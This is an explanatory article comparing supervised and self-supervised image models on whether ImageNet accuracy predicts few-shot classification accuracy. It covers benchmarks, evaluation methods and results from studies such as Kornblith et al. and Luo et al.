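# Does ImageNet accuracy predict few-shot performance? Supervised and self-supervised models compared

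## ImageNet accuracy, few-shot tasks and how a predictor is tested

People who need an image classifier usually adapt a pretrained model, a neural network already trained on a large dataset, to their own classes. Suppose a plant pathologist has five labelled photographs of each of five leaf diseases. Hundreds of pretrained models are free to download, but 25 photographs are too few both to adapt the models and to compare them reliably. Often the only score available for every model is its accuracy on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. This accuracy is the share of ImageNet's validation images for which the model's single top prediction is correct. The pathologist needs to know whether a model with higher ImageNet accuracy will also classify the leaf diseases more accurately.

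*A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that ImageNet accuracy predicts few-shot performance well for models trained without human labels but poorly for those trained with them. Other studies point instead to training details or to how much the new images differ from ImageNet's.

### ImageNet and two ways of pretraining on it

The dataset comes from a yearly competition that began in 2010. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe how they built it. They chose 1,000 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, queried image search engines for each category, and paid crowd workers to vote on whether each picture showed the category. The version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training images, between 732 and 1,300 per class, and 50,000 validation images,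 50 per class. A hand check of 1,500 test images found five wrong labels. Dog breeds make up 120 of the 1,000 classes, so 12% of the images used to score a model are of dogs.

A supervised model learns from the class labels. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers called its feature vector (2,048 numbers in ResNet-50, a widely used network), and a final output layer turns the features into a probability for each of the 1,000 classes. Training usually minimises softmax cross-entropy, a loss equal to −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.22 when *p* is 0.8 and 2.30 when *p* is 0.1. Developers usually also add regularisers, which discourage the network from fitting its training images too closely, crop and recolour the images (augmentation), and set a schedule for the size of the training steps. These choices and the loss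 make up the training recipe, which is separate from the architecture, the layout of the network.

A self-supervised model never sees the labels. Its developers invent a task whose answers are already in the images. SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, is the standard contrastive example, and *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) sets out its steps. The training program takes a batch of images and alters each one twice at random, which gives two views of every picture. The network maps every view to a feature vector, and a small extra network maps that to a shorter vector *z*. The loss then rewards the network for placing the two views of one picture close together and the views of other pictures far away:

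$$-\log \frac{e^{s(z,\,z^{+})/\tau}}{e^{s(z,\,z^{+})/\tau}+\sum_{z^{-}} e^{s(z,\,z^{-})/\tau}}$$

Here *z*⁺ is the other view of the same picture, the *z*⁻ are views of different pictures, *s* measures similarity, and the constant τ sets how heavily the loss penalizes a *z*⁻ that scores almost as high as *z*⁺. The formula is softmax cross-entropy, as in supervised training, but the network has to pick the other view of the same picture out of the batch instead of the right class out of a thousand.

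Training a masked autoencoder (MAE), a masked-image method, involves hiding most of the patches of a picture and having the network fill in the missing pixels. This task doesn't require the network to produce similar features for two different spaniels, whereas a supervised loss pushes their features together.

### What a few-shot task is

A few-shot task is a classification task with only a few labelled examples per class. One builds a classifier from these examples, called the support set, and tests it on the query set, which holds other images of the same classes. A task with N classes and K support images per class is called N-way K-shot, so the pathologist's problem is 5-way 5-shot. Random guessing would classify 20% of its query images correctly.

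An adaptation method turns a pretrained model and a support set into a classifier. Some methods use frozen features, which means they use the model's output vectors without changing its weights. Fine-tuning continues to train the whole network on the support set.

Accuracy on one small task is a very noisy measurement because it depends on which classes and images were drawn. Researchers therefore draw hundreds or thousands of tasks from one dataset and average the accuracy. *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (Guo, Codella and colleagues, 2019) used 600 tasks per dataset, with 15 query images per class. It reported a mean accuracy of 75.69% for a linear classifier on frozen features on 5-way 5-shot tasks made of satellite images, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.66 points.

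That interval describes the average, and it can mislead someone with a single task. A half-width of 0.66 points over 600 tasks implies that accuracy on individual tasks has a standard deviation of about 8 points. Testing on only 75 query images would by itself produce a spread of about 5 points. The rest comes from how hard the classes are and which support images happen to be drawn. Even with a perfect prediction of average few-shot accuracy, the pathologist would be quite unsure of the accuracy on one particular set of leaves.

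### A worked example: the nearest-centroid classifier

The simplest common adaptation method is the nearest-centroid classifier. It averages the feature vectors of each class's support images to get a centroid, then assigns a new image to the class with the closest centroid. Luo and colleagues used it for all their comparisons of ImageNet and few-shot accuracy.

Take a 2-way 2-shot task, healthy leaves against diseased ones, and a toy model with two features per image. The two healthy support images have the vectors (1, 2) and (3, 2), and the two diseased ones have (5, 4) and (7, 6). The centroids are then

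- healthy: ((1+3)/2, (2+2)/2) = (2, 2)
- diseased: ((5+7)/2, (4+6)/2) = (6, 5)

A query image has the vector (4, 3). Its squared distance is (4−2)² + (3−2)² = 5 to the healthy centroid and (4−6)² + (3−5)² = 8 to the diseased centroid. The healthy centroid is closer, so the classifier labels the image healthy. *Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that also gives a probability, by applying a softmax to the negative squared distances. Here the probability of "healthy" is e⁻⁵/(e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁸), or about 0.95.

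The 0.95 overstates how secure the answer is. Had the task been 1-shot, with only (1, 2) and (5, 4) in the support set, the squared distances would have been 10 and 2 and the answer "diseased". The answer also depends on the distance measure. Guo and colleagues use cosine similarity, which compares the angles between vectors instead of the distances between points. By that measure the query has a similarity of 0.990 to the healthy centroid and 0.999 to the diseased one, so the answer is again "diseased". Luo and colleagues normalise every model's features before adaptation so that differences in scale do not distort the comparison between models.

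Triantafillou and colleagues also point out that nearest-centroid classification is a linear classifier in disguise. Write *x* for the query vector and *c* for a centroid. Then

$$-\lVert x-c\rVert^2 = -\lVert x\rVert^2 + 2\,c\cdot x - \lVert c\rVert^2$$

and the first term on the right is the same for every class, so only the linear part, with weights 2*c* and offset −‖*c*‖², decides between them. The support images fix those weights completely, and nothing remains to train.

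The pretrained model contributes only the positions of the points. A different model would put the same leaves elsewhere, and the classifier does well when images of one class land close together compared with the gaps between classes. Researchers measure a related property, class separation, which is how tightly a model's features cluster within each of its training classes relative to their overall spread. A model can have very high class separation on ImageNet's thousand classes and still scatter leaf diseases at random, because it wasn't trained to tell them apart.

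### The two benchmarks

Most of the evidence on this question comes from two collections of datasets.

| Benchmark | Dataset | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Dataset | ImageNet | photographs of objects and animals | 1,000 |
| | Omniglot | handwritten characters from 50 alphabets | 1,623 |
| | Aircraft | aircraft, by model variant | 102 |
| | Birds | bird species | 200 |
| | Textures | surfaces, by descriptive term | 47 |
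| | Quick Draw | black-and-white doodles from an online game | 345 |
| | Fungi | wild mushroom species | nearly 1,500 |
| | VGG Flower | flowers common in the United Kingdom | 102 |
| | Traffic Signs | German road signs | 43 |
| | MSCOCO | objects cropped out of Flickr photographs | 80 |
| Cross-domain benchmark | CropDiseases | healthy and diseased crop leaves | 38 |
| | EuroSAT | satellite images of land use and land cover | 10 |
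| | ISIC | magnified images of skin lesions | 7 |
| | ChestX | frontal chest X-rays | 8 |

Triantafillou and colleagues built Meta-Dataset because the older few-shot benchmarks had become too easy or too uniform to tell methods apart. In the original version, the number of classes per task is drawn at random between 5 and 50 for most datasets, the classes have unequal numbers of support images, and the support set can hold up to 500 images in total. Some of these tasks therefore have more images than "few-shot" suggests. Luo and colleagues found that the average support set ranges from 88.5 images on Omniglot to 425.2 on Quick Draw. When they compared training and adaptation methods, they used 5-way 5-shot tasks instead, with 2,000 per dataset, and left out the ImageNet portion because their models had already trained on those classes. Later work added MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to the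 benchmark, according to *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (2021).

In the original Meta-Dataset study, Triantafillou and colleagues tuned all their methods on ImageNet's validation classes alone because, they said, performance there was known to be "a good proxy" for performance on other datasets. A proxy is a score that is easy to measure and that people use in place of the one that matters. They therefore assumed a version of the relation that researchers later used the same benchmark to question.

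Meta-Dataset consists mostly of natural images, a limit that *Dynamic Distillation Network for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Recognition with Unlabeled Data* (2021) also notes. Guo and colleagues wanted a test with more domain shift, meaning a larger difference between ImageNet images and those in the new task. They picked four datasets and ordered them by whether the images have perspective, show natural scenes and have colour.

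- **CropDiseases** keeps all three and differs from ImageNet mainly in being so specialised.
- **EuroSAT**, with 27,000 images, loses perspective, because a satellite looks straight down.
- **ISIC** loses natural scenes as well. *Towards Few-Shot Learning in the Open World* (2024) gives its size as 10,015 training images.
- **ChestX** loses colour too. It holds 108,948 X-rays of 32,717 patients, according to *SVasP* (2024), and its disease labels come from automatic text mining.

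The tasks are always 5-way, with 5, 20 or 50 support images per class. *Interpretable Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* (2026) still uses the benchmark with the same set-up.

Models can score much further above chance on some of the four datasets than on others. With five images per class and a linear classifier on frozen features, Guo and colleagues' small supervised network reached 87.48% on CropDiseases and 25.35% on ChestX, where guessing gives 20%. When every model scores within a few points of chance, differences between models are small compared with the noise, and a weak correlation with ImageNet accuracy may only mean that there was little difference to predict.

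### Three ways to get an ImageNet score

"ImageNet accuracy" sounds like one measurement, but researchers obtain it in three ways, and the choice depends partly on the kind of model.

A supervised model's ImageNet accuracy can be measured with its own output layer, as the share of the 50,000 validation images for which the class with the highest probability is correct. A self-supervised model has no such layer because it was trained without class labels.

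Self-supervised models are usually scored on ImageNet by training a linear classifier on their frozen features. This classifier is a new output layer trained on labelled ImageNet training images, so the measurement uses labels even though pretraining did not. Chen and colleagues reached 76.5% with SimCLR this way, and reported that this matched a supervised ResNet-50. Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2020) also used linear-classifier scores when they compared 13 self-supervised models in *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*

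The third way, nearest neighbours, involves no further training. Each validation image gets its class from a vote among the labelled training images with the closest feature vectors. Luo and colleagues scored their self-supervised models this way, using the features of 500,000 training images to save memory.

These methods give different scores. BYOL, a self-supervised method that trains one network to predict another network's features for a second view of the same picture, scored 74.3% when Ericsson and colleagues used a linear classifier and 62.2% when Luo and colleagues used nearest neighbours. Both teams used a ResNet-50 with downloaded weights, so the 12-point gap probably comes almost entirely from how accuracy was measured. A linear classifier can learn to ignore features that don't help name objects, while nearest neighbours uses the distances unchanged. The choice of method may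 matter little among models all measured the same way, but a difference of a few points between a supervised model's output-layer score and a self-supervised model's nearest-neighbour score means very little.

### Testing a predictor across models

Researchers test whether ImageNet accuracy predicts few-shot accuracy by measuring both for a set of pretrained models and plotting one point per model. They then check how closely the points follow a rising line.

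Raw percentages cause trouble here, because five points are worth more in some places than in others. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, therefore convert every accuracy *p* to the logit scale:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds of a correct answer. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% increases the odds from 9 to 19 and adds 0.75 on the logit scale. Raising it from 50% to 55% increases the odds from 1 to 1.22 and adds only 0.20. The first improvement halves the number of errors and the second removes a tenth of them, so it seems right to give the first more weight. The scale matters most when averaging over datasets of differing difficulty, as nearly all these studies do, because a five-point gain on an easy dataset can count almost four times as much as the same gain on a moderately difficult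 one.

Two coefficients summarise the plot. Pearson's *r* measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

where *x* and *y* are a model's two scores and the bars mark averages over the pool. It runs from −1 through 0 to 1. Rank correlation, Spearman's coefficient, applies the same formula to the models' places in the two rankings, so it measures only how far the two scores put the models in the same order. Kornblith and colleagues report both and prefer Pearson's, since it depends less on which networks happen to be in the study. In their data the two never differ by more than 0.11.

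Both coefficients depend on the pool of models, and both can miss a relation that rises and then falls. For example, suppose five models have ImageNet accuracies of 70, 74, 78, 82 and 86% and few-shot accuracies of 76, 80, 82, 80 and 76%. Pearson's *r* and the rank correlation are both exactly zero, although anyone who knew the curve could predict a model's few-shot accuracy from its ImageNet accuracy. The rank correlation is 1 for the first three models and −1 for the last three, so a study that stopped at 78% and a study that began there would reach opposite conclusions.

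A high correlation is also easier to get when the models tested vary widely in ImageNet accuracy, because models that are poor at everything strengthen the trend, even though nobody choosing a model today would consider them. Kornblith and colleagues' 16 networks range from 71.6% to 80.8% on ImageNet, while Luo and colleagues' 32 self-supervised models range from 20.66% to 77.33%.

It also matters whether one wants to predict a score, a ranking or the best model. Predicting a score, such as about 80% on leaf diseases, requires a fitted line and an estimate of how far points fall from it, and the line may differ between datasets. Predicting a ranking requires only that the better ImageNet model usually be the better few-shot model, whatever the percentages. Picking the best model depends only on the top of the list, so a predictor can order a long list quite well and still miss the best model.

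Luo and colleagues call ImageNet accuracy a good predictor of few-shot performance for self-supervised models. In that group, a large version of EsViT has the highest ImageNet score, 77.33%. Its few-shot accuracy, averaged over the Meta-Dataset tasks, is 77.77%, and 14 of the other 31 models do better. The best of them, a small model trained with a method called DINO, reaches 83.33%, although its ImageNet score is 0.39 points lower than EsViT's. Choosing the model with the highest ImageNet score would therefore mean losing 5.6 points of few-shot accuracy, and neither correlation coefficient measures that loss.

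## The case that better ImageNet models transfer better

To score well on ImageNet, a network has to tell apart its many dog breeds, 59 kinds of bird and around 45 foods in photographs it never trained on, so memorising the training pictures isn't enough. A network that makes fewer mistakes has presumably learned better ways of describing fur, feathers, texture and outline, and these should be useful for other photographs too. If so, models that improve on ImageNet will also improve on other tasks, and the pathologist should download the one with the highest score. As Luo and colleagues point out, few-shot researchers could then improve their results just by waiting for better ImageNet models.

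Kornblith and colleagues noticed that computer vision researchers had long assumed that better ImageNet models transfer better, without testing it systematically. The assumption combines two claims. The first is that an architecture that learns ImageNet well might learn any image task well, whatever data it starts from. The second is that the weights a better network learned from ImageNet might be more useful for other tasks. Someone with only 25 photographs to train on depends almost entirely on the pretrained weights.

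### Sixteen networks, one recipe

Kornblith and colleagues studied 16 convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image. The smallest, MobileNet v2, has 2.2 million weights, and the largest, NASNet-A Large, has 84.7 million. They retrained every network on ImageNet instead of downloading the weights. They used the same batch size, schedule and augmentation throughout, and left out several regularisers that some of the original developers had used. Fifteen of the networks scored at most half a percentage point below their published accuracy. NASNet-A Large fell from 82.7% to 80.8% but still came first. All these scores come from the networks' own output layers.

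The 12 target datasets cover food, birds, cars, aircraft, pets, flowers, textures, scenes and general objects, with between 2,040 and 75,750 training images each. The team used every network on every dataset in three ways:

- **Frozen features.** They trained a logistic regression classifier, which is a linear classifier with a softmax cross-entropy loss, on the network's feature vectors.
- **Fine-tuning.** They continued to train the whole network for 20,000 steps, after searching 56 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for the best one.
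- **Training from scratch.** They discarded the ImageNet weights, started the same architecture from random ones and trained it on the target dataset alone.

They then averaged each network's logit-scaled accuracy over the 12 datasets and compared this average with the network's logit-scaled ImageNet accuracy. Pearson's *r* was 0.99 for frozen features, 0.96 for fine-tuning and 0.55 for training from scratch. With frozen features, a straight line accounts for 97% of the variation between networks.

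To put this in percentage points, the table compares the networks with the lowest and highest ImageNet accuracy. Each cell gives the accuracy of MobileNet v2 (71.6% on ImageNet), then that of NASNet-A Large (80.8%).

| Target dataset | Frozen features | Fine-tuning | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 68.4 → 76.9 | 86.2 → 88.9 | 80.9 → 86.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.6 → 78.0 | 80.8 → 87.7 | 75.2 → 79.2 |
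| Stanford Cars | 51.6 → 63.7 | 91.0 → 91.1 | 88.6 → 90.9 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 52.9 → 62.8 | 82.8 → 87.2 | 81.3 → 88.2 |
| Textures | 71.7 → 74.5 | 72.9 → 74.3 | 63.7 → 60.5 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 88.1 → 93.5 | 90.5 → 93.3 | 78.5 → 77.8 |

NASNet-A Large performs best on all 12 datasets, both with frozen features and with fine-tuning, though its fine-tuned margin on Cars is a tenth of a point.

Overlap between ImageNet's training set and the target datasets can't explain much of the better networks' advantage. Kornblith and colleagues found that shared images make up at most 2.3% of any target test set. They also found that choosing a better network could help as much as using a method designed specifically for transfer. By fine-tuning ordinary ImageNet models, they matched or beat the best published accuracy on half of the 12 datasets, once they used the same image sizes as the earlier work.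 On a dataset of scenes, a fine-tuned Inception v4 even beat the best single networks that other researchers had pretrained on photographs of places.

The 0.99 correlation describes an average over 12 datasets, though, and most people need a model for only one. ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers score 76.9%, 78.6% and 79.3% on ImageNet. On Aircraft with frozen features, they score 58.5%, 57.4% and 56.9%, which is the opposite order. These differences are small and some may be due to chance, but the order is also reversed with fine-tuning and with training from scratch. So even under a single training recipe, ImageNet accuracy can rank models wrongly on a particular dataset despite a near-perfect correlation on average.

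### Architecture or learned weights

Training models from scratch tests whether ImageNet accuracy predicts transfer because it reflects a good architecture or useful weights. If only the architecture mattered, ImageNet accuracy should predict performance about as well without the ImageNet weights, whereas if only the weights mattered, the correlation should disappear.

When networks are trained from scratch, how well ImageNet accuracy predicts their performance depends on the size of the target dataset. On the five datasets with more than 10,000 training images, the correlation was strong (*r* = 0.86), so the architecture alone accounts for most of the advantage. On the seven smaller ones, *r* was 0.29, which wasn't statistically significant. This doesn't rule out a relation, because with only 16 networks the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7. Across all 12 datasets, the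 correlation clearly increased with dataset size (*p* = 0.0002). There was no such trend with frozen features or fine-tuning.

Kornblith and colleagues suggest that ImageNet accuracy measures a mixture of capacity and inductive bias. Capacity is how complicated a pattern a network can fit, and inductive bias is its built-in preference for some patterns over others when several fit the data. Extra capacity helps on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images but may be useless or harmful on Pets, which has only 3,680. That would explain why NASNet-A Large does slightly worse on Pets than the far smaller MobileNet v2 when both start from random weights.

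Pretraining changes this because NASNet-A Large can first use its capacity to learn features on ImageNet. With those features frozen, it wins by 5.4 points on Pets. So on small datasets, ImageNet accuracy seems to predict performance mostly through the learned weights. This is encouraging for few-shot learning, where nobody trains from scratch. The prediction therefore depends on how the weights were trained, and two networks with the same architecture can have very different weights.

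### Cars, aircraft and the question of overfitting

A better network's features aren't necessarily good for every task. Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of 192 combinations of network and dataset, but on Stanford Cars and FGVC Aircraft the gain was tiny. Inception v4, the best network on both, reached 93.3% on Cars with fine-tuning and 92.7% from scratch, and 89.0% and 88.8% on Aircraft. Pretraining still made training faster. Averaged over the datasets, Inception v4 came close to its best accuracy about 17 times faster when it started from ImageNet weights.

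The problem is clearer with frozen features. Using them, the same network reached 64.2% accuracy on Cars, almost 30 points below what it reached when trained from scratch on 8,144 car photographs. On Pets, frozen features did better than training from scratch, at 93.4% compared with 81.2%.

ImageNet has 12,455 car pictures, more than Stanford Cars, so a shortage of them isn't the reason. But it sorts them into only 10 broad classes, such as sports cars, while Stanford Cars has 196 classes by make, model and year. Training a network to give two different sports cars the same label does little to preserve the details that distinguish them. By contrast, most of the breeds in Pets are already ImageNet classes. This explanation fits the numbers well, although Kornblith and colleagues didn't test it by changing ImageNet's labels.

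A common worry at the time was that the field had overfitted to ImageNet. Developers had spent years choosing architectures by their scores on the same validation images, and the resulting networks might have suited ImageNet and little else. The paper concludes from these results that "in a broad sense" the field had not overfitted, because networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on the other datasets. But it describes the features as "less general than previously suggested", since the value of ImageNet pretraining shrinks with longer training, more target data and greater divergence from ImageNet's labels.

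### Similar lines for shifted and unfamiliar images

Luo and colleagues cite two later studies alongside Kornblith's as evidence that ImageNet accuracy predicts performance on other vision tasks. Neither involves adapting a model to new classes, so they support the few-shot case only indirectly.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models on pictures from other sources that show the same kinds of object. The models kept their original output layers and received no new training. For the 78 standard models, they fitted a line between logit-scaled accuracy on ImageNet and on each new set. The line explained practically all of the variation on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, 95% on ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes), 95% on one set of video frames and 83% on another, whose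 categories match ImageNet's less well. Accuracy dropped on the new pictures, but the models that were more accurate on ImageNet were still more accurate.

Taori and colleagues then used the line as a baseline. They define a model's effective robustness as

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ its accuracy on the new one, and β the accuracy that the line predicts. A model that scores 67% where the line predicts 65% has an effective robustness of two points. Most techniques that developers had designed to make models robust gave almost nothing by this measure. The main exceptions were some models with far more training data, such as a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, which lay 2.1 points above the line. More data didn't guarantee a gain, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images lay 0.23 points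 below it.

The shape of the relation also depends on how the test images were chosen. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than a ResNet-50 score near chance on it, but above that level each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A single straight line would therefore predict ImageNet-A accuracy poorly, even though models with higher ImageNet accuracy still score higher.

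Taori and colleagues showed that models that do better on ImageNet still do better when the images change but the classes stay the same. Luo and colleagues describe this work as evidence about domain generalisation, but that term strictly means training on several kinds of image and testing on a new kind. Taori and colleagues note that they tested no algorithms of that type.

Later researchers kept the line as a reference. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), for example, uses the same calculation to measure how far models lie above it. But the relation doesn't always hold. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes an experiment on handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue to the label. When some training labels were wrong and the models fitted them completely, higher accuracy on the original kind of data no longer went with higher accuracy on the shifted kind. With clean labels, or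 when training stopped early, the usual relation held.

The other study concerns open-set recognition, in which a classifier has to notice that a picture belongs to none of the classes it knows. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) measures this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen picture of a known class gets a higher confidence score than one of an unknown class. Guessing gives 50%. On small benchmarks, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and AUROC was 0.95, although one might expect a network that fits its known classes very closely to be worse at noticing unknown ones.

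For ImageNet models, they built two sets of 1,000 unknown classes, one close in meaning to ImageNet's classes and one further away. Across architectures, the correlation was 0.88 on the closer, harder set and 0.63 on the more distant, easier one. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 on both. They suggest that a network that makes fewer errors also tends to have better calibrated confidence, so its low confidence is a more reliable sign of an unfamiliar picture.

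Follow-up studies had conflicting results. In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 public ImageNet classifiers and again found a positive correlation. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) found a positive correlation on small datasets but a negative one on large datasets, although two of them had worked on the original study.

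*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares 56 ResNet-50 models that differ only in how they were trained, using 21 methods of detecting unfamiliar images. Detection improved with ImageNet accuracy up to the standard model's 76.19% (rank correlation 0.38), but the improvement essentially stopped beyond that point (rank correlation −0.08). The earlier studies may therefore disagree simply because they tested different models. The decline beyond that point also varied a lot between detection methods and was absent for one of them.

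Kornblith and colleagues compared architectures trained with one recipe and found that transfer performance rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy. When Krumpl and colleagues instead varied the training recipe on a single architecture, for a different task, higher accuracy eventually stopped helping. A one-point gain in ImageNet accuracy probably helps more on other tasks when it comes from a better architecture than when it comes from heavier regularisation or augmentation, though neither study compares the two directly.

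### How far the evidence reaches

Kornblith's target datasets range from 20 training images per class (the flower dataset) to 5,000 (CIFAR-10), while the pathologist has five. In one experiment the team cut datasets down, and with 47 to 800 images in total, logistic regression on frozen features matched or beat fine-tuning. But they used only Inception v4, so the experiment can't show whether the ranking of the 16 networks holds with so few images. They also chose the training settings with a large validation set, which they acknowledge may overstate what people with so little data can achieve.

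All 16 networks were trained on ImageNet's labels, so the results don't show whether the trend holds for self-supervised models, or whether one line would fit both kinds. The shared training recipe is probably a more serious limitation for someone choosing among downloadable models, because those models were trained with many different recipes. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the frozen-feature test with public versions of their networks, the correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.37.

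## The case that ImageNet accuracy predicts few-shot results only for self-supervised models

Luo and colleagues (ICML 2023) tested whether models with higher ImageNet accuracy also do better on few-shot tasks. Among the supervised models they tested, ConvNeXt-L had the highest ImageNet accuracy but the second-lowest few-shot accuracy. MobileNetV2, a much smaller network, scored 13 points lower than ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet and 4.3 points higher on few-shot tasks. For self-supervised models, the two scores mostly rose together.

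### How the comparison worked

The team used models that others had already trained. The supervised ones came from the library of PyTorch, a common software package for neural networks, and the self-supervised ones came from their developers' official repositories. The supervised group covers eight architecture families, from VGG (2015) to ConvNeXt (2022). The paper gives the number of supervised models as 36 in its text but lists 35 in its results table. The 32 self-supervised models come from about a dozen methods, including BYOL, DINO and MAE. All the models in both groups were trained on ImageNet.

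For each model, the team then

1. recorded its ImageNet accuracy (using nearest neighbours for the self-supervised models, so the two groups' scores aren't on the same scale),
2. measured its accuracy with a nearest-centroid classifier on tasks from the nine Meta-Dataset datasets other than ImageNet, and
3. plotted one accuracy against the other, separately for each dataset and for the average of the nine.

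The tasks were almost certainly 5-way 5-shot, because a supervised ResNet-50 scores 79.33% here, close to its 78.96% in the paper's main 5-way 5-shot comparison and well above its 62.88% with one image per class. The 95% confidence intervals in that main comparison are about ±0.4 points, so a half-point gap between two models is little evidence that one is better.

### Supervised models: a rise, then a fall

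The table groups the 35 supervised models into five bands by ImageNet accuracy and gives each band's mean few-shot accuracy, calculated from Luo and colleagues' results for individual models.

| Dataset | Below 70% (5 models) | 70–74% (11) | 74–78% (8) | 78–82% (6) | Above 82% (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 56.1 | 59.3 | 61.5 | 58.7 | 54.8 |
| Birds | 87.8 | 91.3 | 93.1 | 92.9 | 89.9 |
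| Textures | 79.3 | 81.1 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Fungi | 72.2 | 73.9 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 68.6 |
| VGG Flower | 94.0 | 94.3 | 95.1 | 94.8 | 92.9 |
| Quick Draw | 68.3 | 68.0 | 70.3 | 73.1 | 72.5 |
| Traffic Signs | 76.4 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 76.7 | 73.6 |
| Omniglot | 93.5 | 93.4 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 94.7 |
| MSCOCO | 70.9 | 74.3 | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.5 |
| Average | 77.6 | 79.3 | 80.6 | 80.2 | 78.0 |

On the first five datasets, few-shot accuracy rises and then falls as ImageNet accuracy increases, so plotting error gives a U-shaped curve. Luo and colleagues put the turning point at about 77% ImageNet accuracy (23% error). They call this the best level of 2017 and cite DenseNet as an example, although some networks that Kornblith and colleagues compared in 2018 were already above 80%. Luo and colleagues find no clear relation on Quick Draw, Traffic Signs and Omniglot. On MSCOCO, whose everyday objects resemble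 ImageNet's, few-shot accuracy rises and then roughly levels off.

The curve is fairly shallow. All 35 models lie within 5.5 points of each other on average, and the drop from the middle band to the top one is 2.6 points. That drop is larger on Fungi (6.0 points) and Aircraft (6.8), where models must tell similar species or aircraft variants apart. The pathologist's leaf diseases probably resemble these tasks more than MSCOCO.

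All five models in the top band are Swin or ConvNeXt models, so the fall in few-shot accuracy may be due to these two architectures. ConvNeXt contributes a lot to it. Without the four ConvNeXt models, the supervised models with the highest ImageNet accuracy would be Swin-S and Swin-B, which score 79.4% and 79.3% on few-shot tasks. Those scores are below the best supervised model's 81.5% but level with the older ResNet-50's.

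The fall also appears within families, however, where the models have more in common:

| Family | ImageNet accuracy, lowest to highest | Few-shot accuracy of the same two models |
|---|---|---|
| VGG (without batch normalisation) | 68.0 → 71.4 | 76.0 → 77.8 |
| RegNetY | 76.0 → 79.8 | 81.5 → 80.4 |
| Swin | 80.7 → 83.0 | 80.9 → 79.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 81.7 → 83.7 | 78.2 → 76.6 |

Within each of the three newer families, few-shot accuracy falls with every increase in ImageNet accuracy, though some of the changes are tiny. The curve is therefore less likely to reflect only differences between families. This doesn't show that higher ImageNet accuracy causes the decline, because the models with higher ImageNet accuracy in each family are also larger, and size alone might explain it.

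### Self-supervised models: a rise that stops near the top

Luo and colleagues report a clear positive correlation for the self-supervised models. The same kind of banding shows it:

| ImageNet accuracy (nearest neighbours) | Models | Mean few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 5 | 60.6 |
| 50–60% | 4 | 71.6 |
| 60–70% | 11 | 76.6 |
| 70–75% | 6 | 81.4 |
| Above 75% | 6 | 80.4 |

The few very weak models make the trend look stronger, but it holds without them, since few-shot accuracy still rises by almost ten points between the 50–60% band and the 70–75% band. Someone choosing between a model from 2018 and one from 2022 could use the ImageNet score with some confidence.

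Above 75% ImageNet accuracy, the relation disappears. The six models there range from 77.8% to 83.3% on few-shot tasks, whereas the six models just below them all score between 81.2% and 81.8%. In two families, the larger models do worse on few-shot tasks, as in the supervised pattern, although they trained without labels. Across iBOT's three vision transformers (networks that cut an image into patches and compare them), accuracy rises from 73.1% to 76.4% on ImageNet and falls from 81.3% to 78.6% on few-shot tasks. Across EsViT's three Swin models, it rises from 74.3% to 77.3% on ImageNet and falls from 81.3% to 77.8% on few-shot tasks.

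There are also large exceptions on individual datasets. An EsViT model has the highest ImageNet score of all but reaches only 37.7% on Aircraft, less than the 43.3% of InstDisc, an early method that scores 39 points lower on ImageNet. On Quick Draw, a large MAE model reaches 75.9%, close to the best score of any self-supervised model (77.2%), though its ImageNet accuracy is 42.6%. MAE models are poor at telling birds or mushrooms apart with a nearest-centroid classifier but do very well on doodles and handwritten characters.

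ImageNet accuracy is more useful for separating good self-supervised models from bad ones than for identifying the best one. The supervised model with the highest ImageNet accuracy is 4.9 points below the best supervised model in few-shot accuracy. The same gap among self-supervised models is slightly larger, at 5.6 points, even though the correlation is much stronger in that group. The gap is larger mainly because the self-supervised models differ much more from each other.

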